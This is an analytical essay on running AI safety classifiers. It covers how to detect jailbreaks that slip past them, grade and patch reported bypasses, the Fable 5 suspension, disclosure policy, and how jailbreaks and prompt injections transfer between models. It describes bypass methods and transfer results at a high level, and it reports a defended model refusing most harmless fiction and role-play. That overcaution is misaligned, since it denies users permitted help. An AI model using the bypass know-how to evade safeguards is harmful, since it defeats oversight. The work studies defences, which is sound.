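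OpenAI comes closest to measuring this decline. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 0.056% of the new model's turns might break OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. This figure is a forecast for a new model rather than a record of how an old one performed, and OpenAI warns that both the traffic and its labelling methods change over time. In another 2026 system card, OpenAI says it keeps monitoring after launch, but that changes in policies, graders and datasets make many older scores hard to compare with new ones.

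Even a company with full access to its traffic can count only the attacks it detects, because a successful attack that nobody detects looks like an ordinary conversation. Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful requests a day and the catch rate falls from 95% to 50%. Blocked requests drop from 950 to 500. The company would record the same drop if the catch rate had stayed at 95% and nearly half the attackers had given up.

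Reviewing a random sample of the traffic that got through can distinguish the two, but it takes a lot of work. If the service handles a million prompts a day, the 500 missed requests are one in 2,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 prompts would find about five. To estimate the total to within about 20%, they would need to find roughly 100 missed requests, which means reading 200,000 prompts.

Reading only the prompts that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it misses attacks that the classifier rates as clearly safe. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attacks optimised against one classifier scored about 0.01 on it, the same as safe text. The study's alarm, which looks for shifts in a classifier's scores, worked in 17 of 20 simulations in which researchers began inserting real jailbreaks at a known moment. But it could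 not detect the optimised attacks from the targeted classifier's scores. A different classifier's scores did shift, though this is based on only 22 examples.

Tests of self-updating safeguards can have the same gap. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measured how quickly a safeguard learned from 992 new jailbreaks, all of which it had already detected as unusual. The result therefore does not show how quickly the safeguard would learn from attacks it fails to notice, or whether it would learn from them at all.

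An operator needs a second source of evidence that does not depend on the first classifier's decisions. *JailbreaksOverTime* considered using its detector's flags to choose which prompts the monitor should examine, but rejected this because the monitor would never receive the prompts the detector had missed. It instead selected prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 57% drew harmful answers, and the monitor could detect three-quarters of those. The monitor still relied on a moderation tool to recognise harmful answers, so an answer disguised in code words could escape both.

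An operator with two detectors can also estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 900 attacks flagged by one detector and 600 flagged by the other, with 570 on both lists. If the detectors fail independently, the total is about 900 × 600 / 570, or 947. The combined lists contain 930, so both detectors missed about 17. If they tend to fail on the same attacks, the true number is higher. The operator may learn of these additional attacks only from outsiders, as Anthropic did when Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

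## Responding when a new bypass appears

A company may learn of a new bypass from its own monitoring, a paid tester, another company, a government or a post on social media. Its staff have to reproduce the bypass, judge how serious it is, and decide whether to patch the safeguard, restrict the model or withdraw it. They then check that any fix also stops variants, and tell whoever reported the bypass what they did.

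### Reproducing and grading a report

Public claims of a bypass are often hard to assess. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, which the hacker had supported with screenshots. Screenshots alone can't settle such a dispute. Staff need the full prompts and settings, and have to run the prompts several times because results vary. With Fable 5, they also have to check which model answered, because blocked requests go to a weaker one.

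Stored conversations let a company find out who else has used the technique and since when. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the policy has "real costs" for the company's relations with customers.

The next step is to assess how much the jailbreak helps an attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria.

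| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers significantly speed up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

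Staff add the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level, for example if no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Discoverability can also change overnight if somebody posts the technique, so a company has to regrade a jailbreak when circumstances change.

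The rule about zero gain keeps staff from spending a week on a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. But if three models will already find a certain kind of flaw for anyone who asks, the rule also lets a fourth developer grade the same behaviour as harmless. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it argued that a reported bypass gave attackers no new ability, and the rule would probably have put that bypass at level 0. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the developer to measure the gain.

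0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a bug bounty programme for AI systems, bases 40% of its score on the share of vendors and models that a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on every company's chatbot therefore scores higher, even if the answers it produces are available elsewhere. The 0DIN score is more useful for deciding whom to warn, while Anthropic's is more useful for deciding how urgently one company must act.

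### Patch, restrict or withdraw

The harm that a known jailbreak can do before its repair depends roughly on how often people use it and for how long:

exposure ≈ harmful uses per day × days until repair

The count of days starts when attackers first use the jailbreak, which may be well before the company hears of it. Suppose attackers get 20 harmful answers a day, the company learns of the jailbreak on day 15, and a patch takes another 10 days. The table compares the company's options both if the jailbreak stays private and if somebody publishes it on day 15, raising the number of harmful answers to 500 a day.

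| Response on day 15 | Total harmful uses if private | Total if published |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model available until the patch is ready | 500 | 5,300 |
| Leave it available, but finish the patch in 5 days | 400 | 2,800 |
| Restrict access in a way that stops 90% of uses | 320 | 800 |
| Withdraw the model until the patch is ready | 300 | 300 |

In every row, 300 of the uses happened before the company knew about the jailbreak. Discovering it on day 5 would have prevented 200 of those uses, the same number that withdrawing the model on day 15 prevents in the private case.

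Restriction can mean blocking a whole topic, sending it to a weaker model, or moving some accounts to stricter settings. When the jailbreak is private, restriction works almost as well as withdrawing the model, and other users keep their access. Withdrawal becomes easier to justify when the jailbreak is public, when no restriction covers it, or when one answer could cause a catastrophe, which makes the number of uses the wrong measure. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, before it has a full fix. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

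### Patching from a few examples

Blocking only the reported prompt is of little use, because attackers can reword it. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested whether a company could block a whole type of attack after seeing one or a few successful examples.

Researchers tested six published attack strategies against three models, including GPT-4o, each behind an input classifier. For every strategy, they gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, which they call "proliferation". They then trained the classifier on the original, the imitations and harmless prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

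With one example per strategy, new attacks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The success rate for altered versions of each strategy, which the classifier had not seen, fell more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded an average of about 1.3% of the time when the researchers trained the classifier on the full set of imitations, compared with 12% when they trained it on the single example repeated many times. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the known types but did considerably worse on the altered versions.

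If attackers kept trying at the same rate, a 240-fold cut would reduce 20 harmful uses a day to about 30 a year. A 15-fold cut would leave nearly 490 a year, almost as many as in the 25 days before the patch in the private case above. A patch may hinder attackers who can retry freely even less, because they can often offset a 15-fold drop in the chance of success by making 15 times as many attempts. A quick patch therefore works best alongside measures that penalize failed attempts, such as closing accounts.

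The altered attacks were also easier to stop than real ones, because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, whereas an attacker would keep testing new ones against the patched classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks around it, and leave the question for further research. The repaired LADE filter lost half its accuracy to a new attack, which suggests that this gap is serious.

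Peng and colleagues also set three conditions for relying on this approach. The company must notice the jailbreak, and in their experiments they assumed it could recognise a harmful answer after sending it. It must have a process for updating the system quickly. Each failure must also do limited harm, so that the company has time to respond. Fraud or ordinary hacking may meet this last condition, especially if the attacker needs many exchanges with the model, but a request does not meet it if a single answer could help cause mass casualties.

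Later work supports updating filters but does not yet show that updating is enough. *AdaptiveGuard* tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used classifier, on three kinds of jailbreak that were new to it. The classifier caught 50% of one kind, 20% of another and 12% of the third, so an operator who does not update such a classifier can expect it to miss many attacks when a new technique appears.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) applies the idea in a working product. A small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters screens live conversations while three AI agents behind it look for failures. The agents update the classifier only after a failure is confirmed, either a new form of jailbreak or a harmful subject that the classifier did not cover. The researchers followed the product through six such updates. Separating the two kinds of failure is sensible, since a missing subject needs a policy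 change as well as new training examples. Weekly retraining on a classifier's own labels needs no confirmation, but it gives attackers more opportunity to slip in misleading data. The drawback of waiting for confirmation is that an attack nobody notices triggers no update.

### Training against attacks nobody has reported

A developer can also try to generate new jailbreaks before attackers do and train the model to refuse them. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rewrite harmful requests to get past another model's refusals, then trained the second model to refuse the rewrites that had worked.

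The attacking model received no examples of known jailbreaks. It learned by trial and error from a reward with two parts:

reward = bypass score × intent score

The bypass score is zero if the target refuses and rises with the detail and plausibility of its answer. The intent score measures how well the answer serves the original harmful request. The two scores are multiplied, so the attacker gains nothing by turning the request into a harmless one that the target will answer.

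Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the trained defender, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, against five kinds of attack not used in training. They graded answers from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a detailed and convincing harmful answer. The average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. It fell by half or more for some attacks, but only by 20–28% for the adaptive attack PAIR. On one of the two test sets, attacks translated into less common languages became more effective, although their scores stayed low.

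In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the training with jailbreaks from PAIR alone, as an operator might after receiving reports of a single technique. The defender improved sharply against PAIR but less against most of the other attacks, and the average reduction was 28.6%. Training on a wider range of attacks gave broader protection.

It also led to many needless refusals. The trained model answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test made of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. It refused none of 100 everyday requests from a standard set, so testing on those alone would have missed the problem. The table gives results for some of the XSTest groups, each with 25 prompts.

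| Harmless prompts about | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts such as games and stories | 8% |

The model's score for general helpfulness also dropped, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in reasoning.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the model's learned tendency to refuse fiction and role-play by citing earlier research in which 98% of jailbreaks collected from the public used some form of pretending. But an operator needs to know what share of fictional prompts are jailbreaks. If it is one in a thousand, a model that refuses most fiction turns away hundreds of novelists and game players for each attacker it stops. The defender may suit a bank's customer service desk, where nobody needs role-play, much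 better than a general chatbot. The experiment used only one small model, and a larger one might learn to separate jailbreaks from harmless fiction more accurately.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from every customer. Its other models stayed available.

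According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company believed the order arose from a report in which a user asked Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

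The government's stated concern was broader than one technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers could not affect. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. He also said this type of letter did not require review by other departments.

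A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls on its latest models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Sources on the government's side said that Anthropic had brushed off the first warnings, although officials had told it that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. The article also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

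The most important disagreement is about what the workaround allowed users to do, because that determines how much harm the suspension could prevent. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But it found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If these findings are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model, and the suspension prevented very little misuse of this kind.

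The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the bypass, although the company ran those tests itself and had much to gain from the result. It named the models, so others could check, while the claim about full hacking abilities came from anonymous sources without technical details. Willison (2026) notes that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, also concluded that the bypass amounted to asking the model to fix code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

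When officials acted on 12 June, a short pause to find out more was defensible. They did not know how broad the bypass was, and it affected a model from a family that Anthropic itself considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Waiting risked letting a foreign intelligence service obtain an exploit that nobody could then recall, while a company can restore a model in an afternoon. Using export controls was harder to defend. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access to a model, and the limit based on nationality in practice also cut off American defenders.

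Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

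The 99% figure applies to the specific technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants. Outsiders can't infer from it how well the patch works against an attacker who changes the approach, because defenses in Peng and colleagues' experiments did far better on attacks like the observed example than on altered ones. Because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, customers who had done nothing wrong lost the model for 19 days and then got back a patched version that raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

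### The pressure to loosen

False alarms from successive patches tend to add up. If ten patches each raise the false alarm rate by 0.02 percentage points, a service with 100 million prompts a day will block another 200,000 harmless ones daily. Users notice and complain, and some leave. A company that only tightens its safeguards will eventually have a product that few people can use.

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false alarms after release. The biology classifier was the most extreme case, blocking almost everything. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

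On 7 August Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier, which sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the change to help most with everyday questions, such as the meaning of a lab result, and with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional drug development. Requests in these fields are difficult to judge because the same work can be used to develop drugs or to cause harm. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic offers separate access to researchers it has vetted, which relies more on knowing who sent a request than on judging the request itself.

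It is reasonable for a company to start with a strict classifier and loosen it later, because it can apologise for a false alarm but cannot take back a dangerous answer. But the benefit of loosening is easier to measure than the harm. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100,000 biology requests a week, 20 of them from people who wanted a weapon, and the new one blocks 85% fewer. If it released dangerous requests at the same rate as the rest, 17 of the 20 would now get through. A good classifier might release none of them. The company can measure the drop in blocked requests within a day, but to learn from live traffic which of these two cases it is in, reviewers would have to search the 85,000 released requests for at most 17 dangerous ones.

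An operator should treat a loosened filter as a new release. It can rerun every jailbreak it has patched, since a retrained classifier may no longer block some of them, and give testers a fixed budget to attack the new version. It can also release the change to a small share of accounts first. These steps don't guarantee that the miss rate has stayed the same, but they make a large increase much harder to overlook.

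### Bounties, confidentiality and unanswered reports

All of this depends on hearing about jailbreaks early, and many of the people who find them work outside the company. Anthropic seeks universal jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. An earlier round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. After the Fable 5 suspension, the company opened another channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement.

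In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had programmes for reporting security flaws, those programmes excluded jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

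Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for safety problems and received only an automated reply. He had attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. Legal scholars have raised that possibility, but it remains a guess about this case, and a shortage of staff to read the inbox would also explain the lack of a personal reply.

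Google justifies its policy by saying that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that companies can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Peng and colleagues' results support this for classifiers. Changing what the model itself will refuse is slower, so Google's argument has some force for refusal training. But it doesn't justify turning away reports that could improve a classifier within days.

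Confidentiality is the harder dispute to settle. A company has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until it has a fix, because publishing the jailbreak can multiply the number of attackers, as in the exposure example. But the bounty agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI have no fixed end, and Anthropic's bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Some researchers refuse to sign, which leaves them with no approved way to report chemical or biological jailbreaks.

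Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose the compromise that software security reached decades ago, in which the finder stays silent for a limited period and may then publish. They would still keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, and would allow researchers to tell governments and other affected companies immediately. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and publish how long each company takes to fix the flaws. Companies now grade reports about their own products and have an interest in giving low grades. A clearinghouse would help reduce this conflict of interest, but if it stored working jailbreaks for every major model, it would be a valuable target for thieves.

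Part of this system already exists. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice about two jailbreaks, one called "Inception", that worked on several companies' chatbots. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's coordination process, although companies can still decline to take part.

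Third parties can also hold reports of bypasses. 0DIN, a bounty programme, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already held eleven Fable 5 jailbreaks of its own when a single bypass made headlines. 0DIN benefits from making jailbreaks seem plentiful, and the count doesn't show how many were serious.

A company may need to reopen a jailbreak report that it has accepted and closed. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a researcher's complaint that the Inception jailbreak worked on Claude again, with exactly the same prompts, after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". He also said the company had not answered his emails. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, and it doesn't establish whether the fix never worked or a later update undid it. A company can guard against both by adding each reported jailbreak to the fixed set of attacks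 it reruns after every update, and by giving the reporter a named contact in case the old prompts start working again.

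## Finding out whether different systems share the same weakness

The Inception jailbreak worked on several companies' chatbots, including Claude. If most jailbreaks did the same, a customer who switched products after a bypass would be no safer, and an operator who placed a second filter behind the first would gain much less than you would expect from the two filters' miss rates.

Security researchers call it a monoculture when many users or systems depend on the same defence, or on defences that fail on the same inputs. An attack that works on one then works on the others, so they fail together. This holds within one product because every user faces the same copy. Whether it holds between products depends on transfer, the success of an attack found on one system against a different system.

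### The argument in other software

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the argument about Microsoft Windows, which then had 94% of US consumer sales. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Geer and colleagues distinguished spare capacity from variety, since a backup computer helps when the first one breaks down by chance but not when an attack can reach both. They cited a series of outbreaks as evidence but did not measure how much damage a more varied set of computers would have avoided.

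A post on Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why popular software suffers more from attacks: it attracts more attackers, and an infection spreads easily when the next computer probably runs the same program. The first reason mostly applies to chatbots too, but the second applies only loosely, since people have to copy a jailbreak from one system to another themselves.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the usual warning about monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads". They had already set out the reasoning in a workshop report for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates attacks that exploit mistakes in a computer's setup from attacks that exploit flaws in the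 software itself. A single standard setup reduces the mistakes because experts can prepare it once and carefully, but it makes software flaws more damaging because every computer has them. The workshop supported the Air Force's plan, provided that it included automatic variation between copies of the software. It also found that nobody had a principled way to measure diversity.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later listed flaws in its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He wrote that one system locked down by experts can be safer than two run by less expert staff, and that a second system adds very little variety.

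Safety filters can have both kinds of weakness in the Air Force report. An operator may set the threshold badly or forget to give the filter the earlier messages in a conversation. These are setup mistakes, and a shared, well-tested configuration would help. A jailbreak usually exploits what the filter learned in training, which is a flaw in the product itself, so every customer has it.

Shared tools can also do harm when nobody attacks them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a mathematical model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate computer ranking that is also available to its rival. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the computer ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up from a list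 that may be wrong, instead of an independent judgment. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the shared ranking can be accurate enough that each firm does best by using it whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest that loss could be in its model of a hiring market, and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk.

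These are analogies, not evidence about AI safeguards. The hiring result depends on two firms competing for the same candidates, and two chatbot companies don't compete to block the same jailbreak. Still, as in the analogies, the best choice for each company may not be the best for everyone.

### Two ways to measure it

A transfer table shows how attacks found on one system perform on another. Testers collect attacks that worked on system A, run each one several times on system B, and record how often it succeeds. They repeat this for every pair of systems. The figures below are invented.

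| Attacks found on | Success on A | Success on B | Success on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| B | 48% | 62% | 10% |
| C | 14% | 15% | 61% |

The diagonal matters because some attacks fail on a second try even on the system where they were found. Attacks from A succeed 50% of the time on B, close to their 60% on A itself, so A and B probably share a flaw. B isn't simply a weak system, because attacks from C succeed against it only 15% of the time.

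For two filters in series, an operator needs the joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that get past both. Suppose each filter has a miss rate of p. For each harmful input, record a 1 if a filter misses it and a 0 if it catches it. These records have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Their covariance is the joint miss rate minus p², and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

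joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Both miss, if each misses 1% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3.7% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 1% | 10% |

Correlation between filters' misses raises the joint miss rate most, in relative terms, when the filters are good. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate, and a correlation of 0.3 makes it 31 times as high. For a miss rate p and correlation ρ, the second filter misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the attacks that got past the first. When p is 1%, that share is 1% if the filters are independent and nearly 31% if ρ is 0.3.

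If the filters have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

An operator can estimate ρ by running the same harmful prompts through both filters. Suppose each filter misses 100 of 10,000 prompts, and both miss 31 of the same prompts. The joint miss rate is 0.31%, so ρ is about 0.3. Independent filters would have shared about one miss. The test set has to be large because joint misses are rare. With 1,000 prompts, the operator would expect only about three joint misses, and a count of three is compatible with any ρ from about 0.05 to 0.9.

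The answer also depends on which prompts are in the test. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard, and each of two filters misses 10% of the hard prompts and none of the others. Each filter then misses 1% of all prompts. Even if their misses on hard prompts are independent, both filters miss 0.1% of all prompts. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all prompts, and the correlation ρ is 0.09. Two filters can therefore have correlated misses without sharing training data or code, because some requests are difficult for any filter.

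Neither measure fully accounts for attackers who adapt. The formula describes a fixed collection of prompts, whereas an attacker who can retry will look for prompts that both filters miss. A low correlation makes that search longer but doesn't prevent it. If the filters are independent and each misses 1% of prompts, an attacker who sends 10,000 different prompts can still expect one to get past both.

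### Transfer between trained models

Most published evidence concerns the models' own training, including refusal training, rather than separate classifiers. Interest grew after *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, the gradient-based attack that Lee and colleagues later used against LADE. The paper's text attacks were developed on open-weight models but also worked on the leading commercial chatbots of the time. Those chatbots are long out of date, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

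The largest test since then was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Some participants attacked through the chat and others through prompt injection.

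*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to beat the less robust ones. Models from the same company had similar weaknesses, as with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. One reusable attack, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 45–58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33% on models from two other companies. The paper warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

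A second competition, on prompt injection alone, produced more detailed figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants. They selected up to nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and reran them on 15 models.

| Model on which the attacks were found | Success on other models |
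|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks therefore transfer mostly from models that are hard to break to models that are easier to break. Attacks developed on a weak model pose little threat to a very robust one, but a company with a weaker model has to worry about attacks on everyone else's. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, resisted 84% of the whole collection, but at least 44% of the attacks developed on Opus 4.5 worked on it.

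Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. Much of the pattern in the table could also appear if some models were easier to attack overall than others, so it is weak evidence that any two of them share a particular flaw. But they also found one family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which is harder to explain by that difference alone.

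These transfer rates may be too high. Participants could adjust an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so some attacks in the collection had in effect been developed against several models. The figures in the Opus 4.5 row are uncertain because only 44 attacks came from that model. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, where each attacker worked on one target at a time, the transfer rate was only 12%. An operator who wants to know the transfer rate between two particular systems has to test those two.

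### Why similar models fail together

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines how to predict which models share jailbreaks. The researchers applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times. The researchers scored the answers for harmful help, using the average score to measure a jailbreak's strength on the model it came from and the highest score to determine whether it succeeded on another model.

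They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal representation in that model was closest, and then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbour pairs in both lists / neighbour pairs in either list

Because the prompts were harmless, this score does not depend on how the models refuse. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not guarantee that two models have different weaknesses. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

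Angell and colleagues then tested whether similarity causes transfer. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the lists went from sharing roughly 44 of every 100 neighbours to 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied, even though the imitator had never trained on that model's answers to harmful requests.

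This is good evidence of a cause, at least for open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. It also suggests that training a model on a competitor's answers may make its weaknesses more like those of the competitor's model, even if every answer is harmless. Two products from different companies could then share more weaknesses than a customer would assume.

### Attacks that did not transfer

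Other researchers soon found exceptions to the 2023 result. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried the same general kind of attack on 13 open models and found that it transferred inconsistently between them. Models trained by comparing better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the attack targeted them directly. Those trained only on examples of good answers refused ordinary harmful requests but were much more vulnerable to the attack.

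The clearest failure of attacks to transfer came from models that accept images as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open models, adjusting images until each one caused the model under attack to answer harmful requests. The images always worked on that model and almost never on any other, even when two models shared the same image component or underlying language model. An image that worked on eight models at once still failed on a ninth.

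Attack images transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. When models had the same starting point and overlapping training data, an image made to attack one raised the score for harmful answers on the others from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Images made by attacking eight close relatives of a model together worked almost fully on that model. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find transferable attacks, but did not claim that none exist.

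*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation using two networks that always give the same output for the same input but arrange the information differently inside. A text attack enters both networks as the same words, so it has the same effect on both. The effect of an attack on the internal numbers depends on how each network arranges them. If an attack δ changes the first network's output by w · δ, it changes the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the matrix that relates the two arrangements. The two effects match only if the arrangements happen to line up.

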